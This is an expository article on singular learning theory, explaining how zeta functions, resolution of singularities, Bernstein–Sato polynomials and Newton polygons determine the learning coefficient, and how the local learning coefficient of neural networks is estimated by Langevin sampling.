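# Zeta functions and Bernstein–Sato polynomials in singular learning theory

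## What the learning coefficient is and how a zeta function encodes it

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics for models with partly redundant parameters, where many parameter settings describe the data equally well. The statistician Sumio Watanabe founded it in the late 1990s. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, a positive rational number that determines how heavily Bayesian model comparison penalises complexity as data accumulate. In classical statistics, half the number of parameters plays this role. Watanabe showed how to obtain λ from a zeta function, an integral that depends on a complex variable z and becomes infinite at certain values of z. The theory covers neural networks, among other models, and the research group Timaeus uses a local form of λ to study them.

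### Regular and singular models

The theory starts from a model, a true distribution and a prior. The model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each parameter w in a closed, bounded region of d-dimensional space. The true distribution q(x) is the source of the data, n independent observations X₁, …, Xₙ. The prior φ(w) is a probability density that weights the parameters before any data arrive. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model compares the two at each w:

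K(w) = ∫ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x|w) ) dx

K(w) is the average log-likelihood per observation lost by using p(x|w) in place of the true distribution. It is never negative, and is zero exactly when p(x|w) is the true distribution. A parameter w0 with K(w0) = 0 is called a true parameter. If the model has no true parameter, the theory uses K minus its minimum instead.

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) defines a model as regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how fast the distribution changes as w moves in each direction, and at a true parameter it equals the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of K. A model that fails either condition is singular.

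A single parameter value can make a model singular. The exercise set *Singular learning theory* takes a normal distribution with variance 1 and writes its mean as μ³ instead of μ. Cubing is one-to-one, so different values of μ still give different distributions, and the family contains the same distributions as before. But the Fisher information is now 9μ⁴, which vanishes at μ = 0, so the model is singular.

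Neural networks fail both conditions, and on a larger scale. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, changing its incoming weights has no effect. According to the exercise set, a regression model with squared error is singular at w exactly when moving in some direction leaves the output unchanged, to first order, for every input. Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, attributes the problem to hidden structure. Models that estimate hidden variables, including Gaussian mixtures, hidden Markov models, Boltzmann machines and neural networks, have Fisher matrices that are degenerate at some parameters.

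### Where the usual penalty comes from, and why it fails

Bayesian statisticians compare models by the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model and prior together give the data. Minus its logarithm is the free energy:

Fₙ = −log ∫ p(X₁|w) ··· p(Xₙ|w) φ(w) dw

A lower free energy means that the model, including its prior, predicted the data better. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a short argument for how fast the free energy of a regular model grows. In such a model, K is shaped like a bowl around a single true parameter. After n observations, the parameters that still fit lie in a ball of radius about n^(−1/2), whose prior volume is of order n^(−d/2), where d is the number of parameters. The negative logarithm of that volume grows as (d/2) log n, which is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the standard formula for choosing among models.

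That argument assumes that K is shaped like a bowl. In a singular model, the true parameters may form a curve or a surface, and K may rise from them more slowly than a quadratic. The volume of the set of parameters that still fit then shrinks more slowly than n^(−d/2), so a penalty of (d/2) log n is too large. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that deep networks do not satisfy the conditions behind the BIC, and that a wrong approximation to the marginal likelihood can lead to the wrong choice of model.

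### The zeta function

Watanabe's replacement for d/2 comes from the zeta function of the model,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

The integral converges when z has positive real part, and ζ extends analytically to the whole complex plane except for isolated poles, all of them negative rational numbers. The largest pole is −λ, and its order is the multiplicity m. Watanabe's *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (1999) proves the resulting formula for the free energy using the Bernstein–Sato polynomial, which makes it possible to extend ζ step by step. It computes λ by resolution of singularities, a change of variables that turns K into a product of powers. Some papers put K(w)^(−z) in the integral instead, so their poles are positive and the smallest is λ.

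One parameter is enough to see how this works. Let K(w) = w^(2k) on the interval [−1, 1], with constant weight 1 in place of the prior. (A uniform prior that integrates to 1 would halve the answer and leave the pole where it is.) Then

ζ(z) = ∫ from −1 to 1 of |w|^(2kz) dw = 2 / (2kz + 1)

The formula is defined for every z except −1/(2k), where it has a simple pole, so λ = 1/(2k) and m = 1. When k = 1, K is quadratic and λ = 1/2, which is d/2 for one parameter. A larger k makes K flatter near its minimum and λ smaller. For example, if the model is a normal distribution with mean μ³ and the true mean is 0, then K = μ⁶/2, so k = 3 and λ = 1/6. The factor of 1/2 multiplies ζ by (1/2)^z, which has no poles or zeros, so it doesn't change λ. If the true mean is not 0, K is quadratic near the true parameter and λ is 1/2 again. The learning coefficient therefore depends on both the model and the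 true distribution.

### Why the pole matters

The link between a pole and a statistical penalty looks odd at first. It goes through a volume. Let V(ε) be the prior volume of the parameters with K(w) ≤ ε, the ones that fit the truth to within ε. As ε shrinks, V follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. In the one-parameter case this is immediate, since w^(2k) ≤ ε means |w| ≤ ε^(1/(2k)), and the interval has length 2ε^(1/(2k)). For ε equal to one millionth the length is 0.002 when k = 1 and 0.2 when k = 3. A small λ means that a great many parameters are nearly right.

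To connect V with ζ, sort the parameters by their value of K. Those with K between t and t + dt have prior volume dV(t), and each contributes t^z, so

ζ(z) = ∫ t^z dV(t)

Near t = 0 the volume law makes the integrand, to leading order, cλ t^(z+λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) dt. Substituting t = e^(−s) and integrating t from 0 to 1 gives

cλ ∫ from 0 to ∞ of s^(m−1) e^(−(z+λ)s) ds = cλ (m−1)! / (z+λ)^m

That is a pole of order m at −λ. The exponent in the volume law determines the pole's position, and the power of the logarithm determines its order.

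The same sorting works on the integral that governs the marginal likelihood, once K stands in for the random data:

∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = ∫ e^(−nt) dV(t)

Only values of t up to about 1/n contribute significantly to the integral, because the exponential makes the rest negligible. Substituting t = s/n gives a factor of n^(−λ) and turns log(1/t) into log n − log s, where log n dominates. The integral therefore behaves like a constant times n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), and its negative logarithm is λ log n − (m−1) log log n, plus a constant.

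Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, describes this using transforms. The zeta function is the Mellin transform of the density dV/dt, and the integral of exp(−nK) is the Laplace transform of the same density. Inverting the Mellin transform recovers the volume law from the poles. This direction matters in practice because we can locate poles algebraically when we cannot measure the volume directly.

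Real data give only a noisy average that fluctuates around K. *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines* shows that this noise changes the expected free energy by at most a constant. Jensen's inequality bounds the expected free energy above by its value with K in place of the noisy version. For the lower bound, the paper proves that the noise in nK(w) is at most A√(nK(w)), where A is a random quantity whose mean square stays bounded as n grows. The noisy version of nK is therefore at least (nK − A²)/2. Replacing n by n/2 changes λ log n by only λ log 2, so the leading terms stay the same.

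The result is the free energy formula, which Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, states in this form (with θ for the multiplicity):

Fₙ = nLₙ(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1)

Lₙ(w) is the average negative log-likelihood of the n observations at w, w0 is a true parameter, and O_p(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. The formula needs technical conditions, chiefly that the log-likelihood ratio be an analytic function of w. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the BIC penalty. For singular models, *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) states that λ is strictly below d/2 if the Hessian of K has determinant zero at some true parameter where the prior is positive.

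A smooth prior that is positive at the true parameters does not affect λ, whatever its shape. Jeffreys' prior, a common default proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, fails this condition because it is zero at the singularities. With it, λ is at least d/2.

λ also sets the rate at which predictions improve. The expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the Bayesian forecast equals the expected increase in free energy from one more observation, once the entropy of the truth has been subtracted. Since λ log n grows by about λ/n at each step, the forecast error should be about λ/n, and Watanabe's 2006 paper states this as a theorem for the case where a true parameter exists. A singular model with a small λ learns faster than a regular one of the same size, at least under Bayesian prediction.

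### A model with two weights

The smallest network-like example is y = abx + noise. It has an input x, two weights a and b in succession, and Gaussian noise of variance σ². Suppose the truth is zero, meaning that y is pure noise. With Gaussian noise K is the mean squared error of the function divided by 2σ², so

K(a, b) = a²b² E[x²] / (2σ²)

which is proportional to a²b². The true parameters are the two axes of the plane, a = 0 and b = 0, and they cross at the origin. The Fisher matrix has determinant zero everywhere, since multiplying a by a constant and dividing b by the same constant never changes the function.

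On the square [−1, 1]², again with weight 1 and leaving the constant aside, the zeta function splits into two copies of the one-parameter integral:

ζ(z) = [2 / (2z + 1)]² = 1 / (z + 1/2)²

The zeta function has a double pole at −1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The volume law can be checked by hand. Levine gives the area of the region a²b² ≤ ε as order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), and the exact value is √ε (4 + 2 log(1/ε)). At ε = 0.0001 that is 0.224, or 5.6 per cent of the square. The regular bowl a² + b² ≤ ε has an area of 0.0003 at the same ε, about 700 times smaller.

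For n = 1,000,000, log n is 13.8, so the regular penalty for two parameters, (2/2) log n, is also 13.8. The singular formula gives λ log n − log log n = 6.9 − 2.6, or about 4.3. Ignoring constants, the difference of 9.5 in free energy corresponds to a factor of roughly 14,000 in the marginal likelihood.

Counting the product ab as the model's only real parameter gives the right penalty when the true product is not zero. The true parameters then form a smooth hyperbola, K rises quadratically away from it, and λ = 1/2 with m = 1, for a penalty of 6.9. When the true product is zero, this count misses the log log n term. In other models, counting parameters can also give the wrong λ. Graziani treats a close relative, y = b·a^r·x^r with r at least 2, which is also a single number multiplying a fixed function of x. Its λ is 1/2 when that number is nonzero and 1/(2r) when it is zero. Watanabe's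 paper on non-regular learning machines analyzes a network with two hidden units, a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), again with zero as the truth. Its four weights would give λ = 2 if the model were regular, but the true value is 2/3, which is not half of any whole number.

### The local learning coefficient

So far λ describes a model over its entire parameter space. Training a network produces a single point w*, and a researcher who wants to know about that point needs a local quantity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define one. Let L(w) be the expected negative log-likelihood, which differs from K(w) by a constant, and let w* be a local minimum of L. Draw a ball B around w* small enough that L is nowhere lower inside it than at w*. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ(w*), comes from the zeta function of that ball,

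ζ(z, w*) = ∫ over B of (K(w) − K(w*))^z φ(w) dw

whose largest pole is −λ(w*). Subtracting K(w*) means that w* need not be a true parameter. Equivalently, λ(w*) is the exponent in the volume law for parameters in B whose loss is within ε of L(w*). When the multiplicity is 1 it has a reading in information terms: λ(w*) is the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region each time the tolerance ε is halved.

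In two of their examples, the loss w₁² + w₂² has an LLC of 1 around the origin, the regular value for two parameters, while w₁²w₂⁴ has an LLC of 1/4. Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates do not change the LLC, because they scale volumes by factors that stay between two positive constants, which cannot alter an exponent. Measures of flatness based on the Hessian lack this property. The exact LLC of a large trained network is usually infeasible to compute, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights near w*. The estimate is a different quantity from the LLC.

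The global coefficient is the smallest local one over the true parameters. Finitely many small neighbourhoods cover the set of true parameters, V(ε) is at most the sum of their volumes, and the term with the smallest exponent dominates as ε goes to zero. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) states that where several points share the smallest λ, the global multiplicity is the largest m among them. In the model y = abx with zero truth, every point on the axes has a local coefficient of 1/2, but only the origin has multiplicity 2, so the origin determines the free energy. In Graziani's model with r = 2, the local coefficient is 1/2 on the line b = 0 away from the origin and 1/4 on the line a = 0, so the global coefficient is 1/4.

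When minima have different losses, which one the posterior favors can depend on the sample size n. Watanabe's 2024 review splits the parameter space into regions, each with its own lowest loss L(w_k) and coefficient λ_k, and shows that the free energy of the whole space is, up to terms of order log log n, the smallest of the values nL(w_k) + λ_k log n. The region that attains this minimum holds most of the posterior probability. Suppose one minimum has a loss lower by 0.001 than another but a coefficient higher by 5. On the leading terms alone, the posterior concentrates near the higher-loss minimum until n reaches about 54,500, and near the lower-loss one after that.

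## Computing the coefficient exactly

Every zeta function so far was simple enough to integrate by hand. Most are not, so to find λ we must locate the largest pole of an integral we cannot evaluate directly. Mathematicians took up this problem long before statisticians did. At the 1954 International Congress of Mathematicians, Israel Gelfand asked about the integral of |f|^s times a smooth function, where f is a polynomial. The integral converges when s has positive real part, and he asked whether it always continues to all complex s.

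The integral of f^s extends to a meromorphic function of s on the whole complex plane. *Bernstein-Sato Polynomials in Commutative Algebra* (Àlvarez Montaner, Jeffries and Núñez-Betancourt, 2021) describes two proofs. Joseph Bernstein and Sergei Gelfand found one around 1970, as did Michael Atiyah independently, by changing variables until f became a product of powers. Bernstein soon found another, which uses a differential equation for the powers of f. Both proofs work for the zeta function of a model, with K in place of f. The change of variables gives λ itself, while the differential equation gives a finite list of candidates for λ, and one natural way of choosing among them is incorrect.

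### Resolution of singularities

If K were a product of powers of the coordinates, the zeta function would split into one-parameter integrals. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a change of variables w = g(u) can always bring this about locally. Away from the zeros of K, the map g is one-to-one. Near each point of the new space there are coordinates in which

K(g(u)) = a(u) u₁^k₁ ··· u_d^k_d

|Jacobian of g| = b(u) |u₁^h₁ ··· u_d^h_d|

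where a and b are never zero. The Jacobian is the factor by which g stretches volume, so it enters the integral. The new space usually needs several overlapping coordinate systems, called charts.

Leaving a, b and the prior aside, each coordinate in a chart contributes an integral of the form

∫ from 0 to 1 of u^(kz+h) du = 1 / (kz + h + 1)

with a pole at −(h+1)/k. The factors left aside are positive and add only poles further to the left. Different charts cannot cancel each other's leading poles, because for real z every chart contributes a positive amount. So λ is the smallest value of (h_i+1)/k_i over all charts and all coordinates with k_i > 0. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates that reach this minimum at the same point.

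Take K = u² + v⁴, whose only zero is the origin. The basic move in a resolution is the blow-up, which replaces a point by the set of directions through it. In practice this means substituting u = v·u₁ in one chart and v = u·v₁ in another. The first substitution gives

K = v²(u₁² + v²), with Jacobian v

The bracket still vanishes at u₁ = v = 0, so that point needs a second blow-up, u₁ = v·t. The two together amount to u = v²t and give

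K = v⁴(1 + t²), with Jacobian v²

Now the bracket is never zero. With k = 4 and h = 2, the ratio is 3/4. The remaining charts give ratios of 3/4 and 1, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1. A regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1.

There is a quick check. The function exp(−nK) splits into a factor in u and a factor in v, so the coefficients of u² and v⁴ add: 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Most models do not separate like this. For the network a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx) with zero as the truth, Watanabe replaces K near the origin by the polynomial (ab + cd)² + (ab³ + cd³)², which stays within constant factors of it. The substitution

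a = x, b = y³w − yzw, c = xzw, d = y

A substitution (where x is now a new coordinate, not the input) turns ab + cd into xy³w, and ab³ + cd³ into a multiple of the same product. The polynomial becomes x²y⁶w² times a positive factor, and the Jacobian is xy³w up to sign. The ratios are 1 for x, 4/6 for y and 1 for w, and the smallest gives λ = 2/3. Finding such a substitution is harder than checking it, which takes a few lines.

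### The b-function

Bernstein's second proof starts from a familiar fact: differentiating x^(s+1) gives (s+1)x^s. The derivative lowers the exponent by one, at the price of a factor that depends on s. Bernstein proved that every nonzero polynomial f has something similar. There is a differential operator P(s), built from the coordinates, their partial derivatives and s, and a nonzero polynomial b(s) such that

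P(s) f^(s+1) = b(s) f^s

The b-function, or Bernstein–Sato polynomial, is the b(s) of lowest degree with leading coefficient 1. Mikio Sato arrived at the same polynomial independently. Masaki Kashiwara and Bernard Malgrange later proved that its roots are all negative rational numbers.

To use this equation on a zeta function, suppose that the prior φ is smooth and falls smoothly to zero at the edge of the parameter space. Multiply ζ by b, replace b(z)K^z by P(z)K^(z+1), and integrate by parts to move the derivatives from K to φ:

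b(z) ζ(z) = ∫ [P(z) K(w)^(z+1)] φ(w) dw = ∫ K(w)^(z+1) [P*(z) φ(w)] dw

Here P* is the operator that integration by parts produces. The integral for ζ converges when the real part of z is above 0, but the last integral converges when it is above −1. Dividing the last integral by b(z) therefore extends ζ one unit to the left, and any pole in the new strip must be a root of b. Applying the same step to the last integral extends ζ by another unit and adds the roots of b shifted left by one as possible poles. Repeating this extends ζ to the whole plane, and each of its poles is a root of b minus a nonnegative integer.

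A root of the Bernstein–Sato polynomial is not always a pole of ζ. For K = w², a quarter of the second derivative of w^(2(s+1)) is (s+1)(s+1/2)w^(2s), so the roots are −1/2 and −1. The pole at −1/2 gives λ. At z = −1, the integral on the right is a quarter of ∫ φ″(w) dw, which is zero because φ′ vanishes at both ends. This zero cancels the factor z + 1, so ζ has no pole at −1.

The same thing happens in a more important example, f = x₁² + … + x_d². Differentiating f^(s+1) twice with respect to x_i gives 2(s+1)f^s + 4s(s+1)x_i² f^(s−1). Adding these up over i, and using the fact that the x_i² sum to f, gives

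(∂₁² + … + ∂_d²) f^(s+1) = 4(s+1)(s + d/2) f^s

The operator on the left is the Laplacian. Dividing by 4 gives the b-function, (s+1)(s+d/2).

### Why the largest root can give the wrong answer

Since −λ is the largest pole of ζ, it is natural to assume that −λ is the largest root of b. This is a common error, and the sum of squares with d = 3 exposes it. Up to a factor of 1/2, this is K for a normal distribution in three dimensions with unknown mean, unit variances and a true mean of zero. The model is regular, so λ = 3/2. Integrating over the unit ball in polar coordinates confirms it:

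ζ(z) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of r^(2z) · 4πr² dr = 4π / (2z + 3)

The only pole is at −3/2, so λ = 3/2. The roots of b are −1 and −3/2, and using the largest root would incorrectly give λ = 1. With a smooth prior, the possible pole at −1 again cancels because the integral of the Laplacian of φ is zero.

The error also affects other models. Àlvarez Montaner and colleagues show that s+1 divides the b-function of every nonconstant polynomial, so −1 is always a root. If λ were always minus the largest root, no learning coefficient could exceed 1, but a regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2.

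The largest root instead gives the log canonical threshold, a complex version of λ. Jaudon (2026), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds and Real Log Canonical Thresholds with Signs*, credits this result to János Kollár and uses the same three-dimensional example to compare the two numbers. The only real solution of x² + y² + z² = 0 is the origin, but the complex solutions form a surface. Near a typical point of that surface, f behaves like a single coordinate, with k = 1 and h = 0, so the ratio is 1. Blowing up the origin gives k = 2 and h = 2, so the ratio is 3/2. The complex threshold is the smaller of the two, 1. The real threshold is 3/2 because the surface has no real points apart from the origin and so doesn't count.

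Geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold of K. The same resolution gives both the real threshold and the complex one. The complex threshold is the minimum of (h+1)/k over every piece of the resolved zero set, and the real threshold is the minimum over the pieces that contain real points, so the real threshold is at least as large as the complex one. The two can also differ when both are below 1. For (x² + y² + z²)², Jaudon finds a real threshold of 3/4 and a complex one of 1/2. In other cases they agree, as for u² + v⁴, whose b-function has roots −3/4, −1 (twice) and −5/4, the largest of which is −λ.

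In *On Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, Saito (2007) answered questions from Watanabe by showing that −λ is always a root of b, though not always the largest. As z approaches −λ, ζ(z) becomes infinite, but the integral of K^(z+1) on the right-hand side stays finite because its exponent is one unit to the right of the largest pole. So b(−λ) must be zero. The same comparison shows that the order of the pole is at most the multiplicity of the root. In the model y = abx with zero truth, K is proportional to a²b², whose b-function is (s+1/2)²(s+1)². The root at −1/2 has multiplicity 2, and the pole there also has order m = 2.

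The b-function therefore narrows λ to finitely many values, and the negative of its largest root is a lower bound for λ. Choosing among these values requires other information. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no general way to tell which root is −λ.

### How Watanabe used the two methods

In 1999 Watanabe used both the b-function and resolution of singularities. He used the b-function to extend ζ, and the resulting poles give the upper bound on the expected free energy. The lower bound also requires a separate bound on the noise in the data. He used resolution only to calculate λ and m. *Mathematical Foundation for Redundant Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2000) uses the two methods in the same way and adds a second term to the average prediction error, which becomes λ/n − (m−1)/(n log n).

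Watanabe's 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, rests on resolution throughout. The reason is statistical. A sample replaces K by a noisy average, and near a singularity the size of the noise relative to √K can depend on the direction of approach. Blowing up gives each direction its own point. In the new coordinates, when a true parameter exists, the sample version of nK takes the form

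nK + √(nK) ξₙ(u)

with √K standing for a product of powers that may carry a sign. The random function ξₙ stays well behaved at the singularities and approaches a Gaussian process as n grows. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, describe the result as a stochastic version of the theory of singular Laplace integrals. It yields the random free energy itself, where the 1999 argument gave only its average. The b-function offers no comparable control of the noise.

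### Newton polygons

General algorithms exist for both methods, but they are rarely practical. The best proved bound on the running time of Hironaka's procedure grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Programs for the b-function work with more than twice as many variables as the polynomial has, and the degrees of the polynomials involved can grow doubly exponentially.

An exact computation of λ usually begins by simplifying K. If another function H satisfies c₁H ≤ K ≤ c₂H near a point, for positive constants c₁ and c₂, then H has the same λ there as K. For regression, Miki Aoyagi proved that if the difference between the model's function and the true one is a polynomial in the input, one can replace K with the sum of the squares of that polynomial's coefficients.

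The next tool is the Newton polygon, which gives a candidate for λ without blow-ups. Each monomial u^a v^b in K contributes the point (a, b) and everything above it and to its right, and the polygon is the convex hull of all these points. The diagonal from the origin enters the polygon at a point (δ, δ), and the candidate for λ is 1/δ. For u² + v⁴, the edge runs from (2, 0) to (0, 4), the diagonal meets it at δ = 4/3, and the candidate is 3/4. With more variables, the polygon becomes a polyhedron and the procedure is the same.

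The candidate is correct whenever K is a sum of squares of monomials. For other functions, Jaudon gives a test that uses the bounded faces of the polyhedron. Each face has a face polynomial, made up of the function's terms whose exponents lie on that face. The test requires that no face polynomial vanish together with all its first partial derivatives at a real point whose coordinates are all nonzero. For a Kullback–Leibler divergence, this simplifies to requiring that each face polynomial be positive at all such points. This is because K is never negative, so its face polynomials aren't either, and wherever one is zero it has a minimum and its first derivatives vanish too. If a face polynomial fails the test, 1/δ is still an upper bound on λ.

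### Families solved by hand

For some families of models, statisticians have found λ for every size. One is reduced-rank regression, the matrix version of y = abx, where the prediction is a product of two matrices applied to the input. Aoyagi and Watanabe found λ for this family in 2005, and in 2024 Aoyagi extended the result to deep linear networks, which multiply any number of matrices. There are also exact results for certain mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines, Bayesian networks and latent tree models.

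Drton and colleagues added factor analysis, which explains the correlations among p observed variables by k hidden factors. If the true distribution needs only r of these factors and is otherwise generic, then m = 1 and

λ = [p(k+2) + r(p−k+1)] / 4

In a model with ten variables and two factors, λ is 14.5 when the true distribution has two factors. This is the regular value, half the model's dimension of 29. When the true distribution has only one factor, λ falls to 12.25. The formula holds for generic covariance matrices, but in the one-factor model the paper finds special ones where λ is smaller than the formula gives.

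A Newton polyhedron is enough to check the case k = 1, r = 0 for p ≥ 3 variables. Each variable has its own noise variance, and these p parameters contribute p/2, as in a regular model. The remaining terms are the correlations, which are products l_i l_j of the factor's weights on pairs of variables. Their squares sum to a polynomial whose monomials all have degree 4. The diagonal (δ, …, δ) meets the polyhedron where pδ = 4, so the correlations contribute 1/δ = p/4. The total, 3p/4, agrees with the formula.

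Published values depend on the author's convention. Drton and colleagues first define the threshold for a collection of functions f₁, …, f_r, using the square root of f₁² + … + f_r². A threshold in that convention is 2λ, so Graziani halves it to get the learning coefficient. The formula above gives λ directly.

### An algorithm for two parameters

In August 2026 Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues published the first algorithm that finds the local λ of any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. One of their examples shows what it adds to a Newton polygon. A one-layer network multiplies its two inputs by a matrix with first row θ₁+θ₂, θ₁² and second row θ₁², θ₂². If the truth is zero, Aoyagi's rule replaces K by

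(θ₁ + θ₂)² + 2θ₁⁴ + θ₂⁴

The diagonal enters the Newton polygon at (1, 1), so the candidate is λ = 1. But the face polynomial (θ₁+θ₂)² vanishes along the line θ₂ = −θ₁, so the test fails. With u = θ₁+θ₂ as a new coordinate, the terms that matter are u² + 3θ₁⁴. The candidate is now λ = 3/4, which passes the test.

The algorithm automates this repair. At each step it computes the polygon and checks whether any edge polynomial has a root of multiplicity greater than δ. If none does, it returns 1/δ. Otherwise it uses the root to make a substitution of the form y → y + cx^p and repeats the process. Alexander Varchenko introduced the underlying method in 1976, but the substitutions can go on forever. For example, if K = ((1+x)y − x)², the zero set is the curve y = x − x² + x³ − …, and each step removes only one term of the series.

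Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that the algorithm can stop after fewer than (d_y + ½)d_x steps, where d_x and d_y are the degrees of the polynomial in x and y. If the polygon still fails the check then, λ is 1 divided by the largest multiplicity among the roots on the edge that the diagonal crosses. In the example, the bound is 5 and the multiplicity is 2, so λ = 1/2. This value is correct because K is the square of a function that could serve as a coordinate.

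They also stacked several layers with the same matrix, raising each layer's output to the power r before passing it on. For r = 2, λ falls from 3/4 with one layer to 1/4 with two and 3/28 with three. All the values they computed fit the formula 3(r−1) / (4(r^L−1)), where L is the number of layers. Computation time rises quickly with depth. For r = 3, the four-layer computation took about 20 minutes, most of it spent writing out the polynomial, and the five-layer computation did not finish within an hour.

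The main restriction is the number of parameters. Varchenko's changes of coordinates do not extend readily to three or more variables, and the authors know of no algorithm for that case that avoids resolution. For a larger network, a researcher can freeze all but two weights and, if K then reduces to a polynomial, compute λ for the remaining pair. This λ describes a two-dimensional slice and is not, in general, the coefficient of the full network.

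## Estimating the coefficient by sampling

The exact algorithm handles at most two parameters, but a trained network can have billions. For models of that size, researchers move the weights at random around w* and estimate λ from the average rise in loss, without computing a zeta function, a resolution or a b-function.

### From the pole to an average

Because the largest pole of ζ is at −λ, the integral of exp(−nK) shrinks like n^(−λ) when m = 1. Multiplying K by a constant β, the inverse temperature, simply replaces n by nβ:

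∫ exp(−nβK(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ C (nβ)^(−λ)

Now take minus the logarithm of both sides and differentiate with respect to β. On the left this gives the average of nK(w) when w has density proportional to exp(−nβK(w)) φ(w). On the right it gives λ/β. Hence

λ ≈ nβ × (average of K)

The volume law confirms the result, which is a useful check because differentiating an approximate formula can give a wrong answer. The prior volume of parameters with K between t and t + dt is proportional to t^(λ−1) dt, so the sampled values of K have a density proportional to t^(λ−1) e^(−nβt). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ) and variance λ/(nβ)². If m is greater than 1, the extra logarithm in the volume law lowers nβ times the mean to about λ − (m−1)/log(nβ).

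In 2013 Watanabe used this relation to build a model selection criterion, the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which is the average of nLₙ at inverse temperature β = 1/log n. The free energy is minus the logarithm of an integral, so it cannot be estimated directly by averaging over samples. But it equals the integral over β from 0 to 1 of the average of nLₙ at inverse temperature β. That average decreases as β rises, so it equals the free energy at exactly one β. Watanabe showed that this β is close to 1/log n for any model that meets the theory's conditions. The WBIC and the free energy have the same leading terms, nLₙ(w0) + λ log n.

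Subtracting nLₙ(w0) and dividing by log n then gives an estimate of λ. Its random error shrinks like 1/√(log n), so going from a thousand observations to a million, which doubles log n, reduces the error by a factor of just 1.4.

The theory works well on a small model. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) fits a mixture of two normal distributions to data from a single normal distribution, for which λ = 3/4. Imai's estimator multiplies the variance of the loss by (nβ)², which also gives λ by the gamma calculation and needs no baseline loss. Over 1,000 simulated datasets at each sample size, it averaged 0.835 for n = 50 and 0.764 for n = 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The model has only three parameters, and Imai used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but requires too much computation for large networks.

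### The local version

WBIC averages over the whole parameter space, while the LLC concerns one minimum. Lau and colleagues therefore replaced the ball around w* with a Gaussian pull towards it. Their samples come from the density proportional to

exp( −nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² )

where γ is the localisation strength. The LLC estimate is

λ̂(w*) = nβ × [ average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*) ], with β = 1/log n

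The Gaussian pull is easier to implement than a hard boundary, but Watanabe's theorem assumes a bounded region, which the Gaussian doesn't provide. Lau and colleagues show that the average still has the form nLₙ(w*) + λ̃ log n for some coefficient λ̃, and they conjecture that λ̃ equals the LLC for suitable γ.

To draw the samples they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which costs about as much per step as ordinary training. Each step computes the loss L_m on a random minibatch of m examples and updates the weights by

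w ← w − (ε/2) [ nβ ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*) ] + noise

where ε is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε in each coordinate. The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose w*, usually the weights at the end of training, and compute its loss on the full dataset.
2. Choose γ, β and the step size.
3. Start several chains at w* and record the minibatch loss at every step.
4. Discard the burn-in, the early stretch in which the loss is still climbing.
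5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.
6. Plot the loss of each chain against time, and compare the chains with one another.

The first step needs care because nβ multiplies any error in the baseline. At nβ = 10,000, a baseline that is too low by 0.001 adds 10 to the estimate. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) demonstrated this on K = u², where λ = 1/2 but using the lowest noisy loss along the chain as the baseline gave an estimate of 11.0.

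The estimate also depends on w* being a minimum. If the loss has a slope g at w*, the chain drifts downhill, and on a linear loss the estimate would be −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. Cai measured this quantity in five small networks during training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. After the first epoch, or pass through the data, it averaged −3,161, which cannot be a learning coefficient because it is negative.

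### Choosing the settings

Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most. If it is too small, the chain does not spread far enough from w* in the time available, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the discrete steps widen the distribution and the estimate is too high, or the chain diverges and gives no estimate. For K = u², Cai calculates that an infinitely long chain would give 0.526 at one step size and 0.556 at twice that, instead of the correct 0.5.

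A standard diagnostic comes from the Metropolis test, a rule that exact samplers use to reject steps with too much numerical error. SGLD skips the test, but a researcher can still compute how often it would have accepted a step. Lau and colleagues recommend an average acceptance probability between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower value calls for a smaller step, and a higher one leaves room for a larger step. (Their paper prints these two adjustments the wrong way round.)

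A chain that is too short also gives an estimate that is too low. The loss should be flat over the steps that are averaged, since even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90 per cent of each chain in their tests on linear networks. Extra steps after the loss has settled mostly add computing time, although a longer chain is more likely to escape to another minimum.

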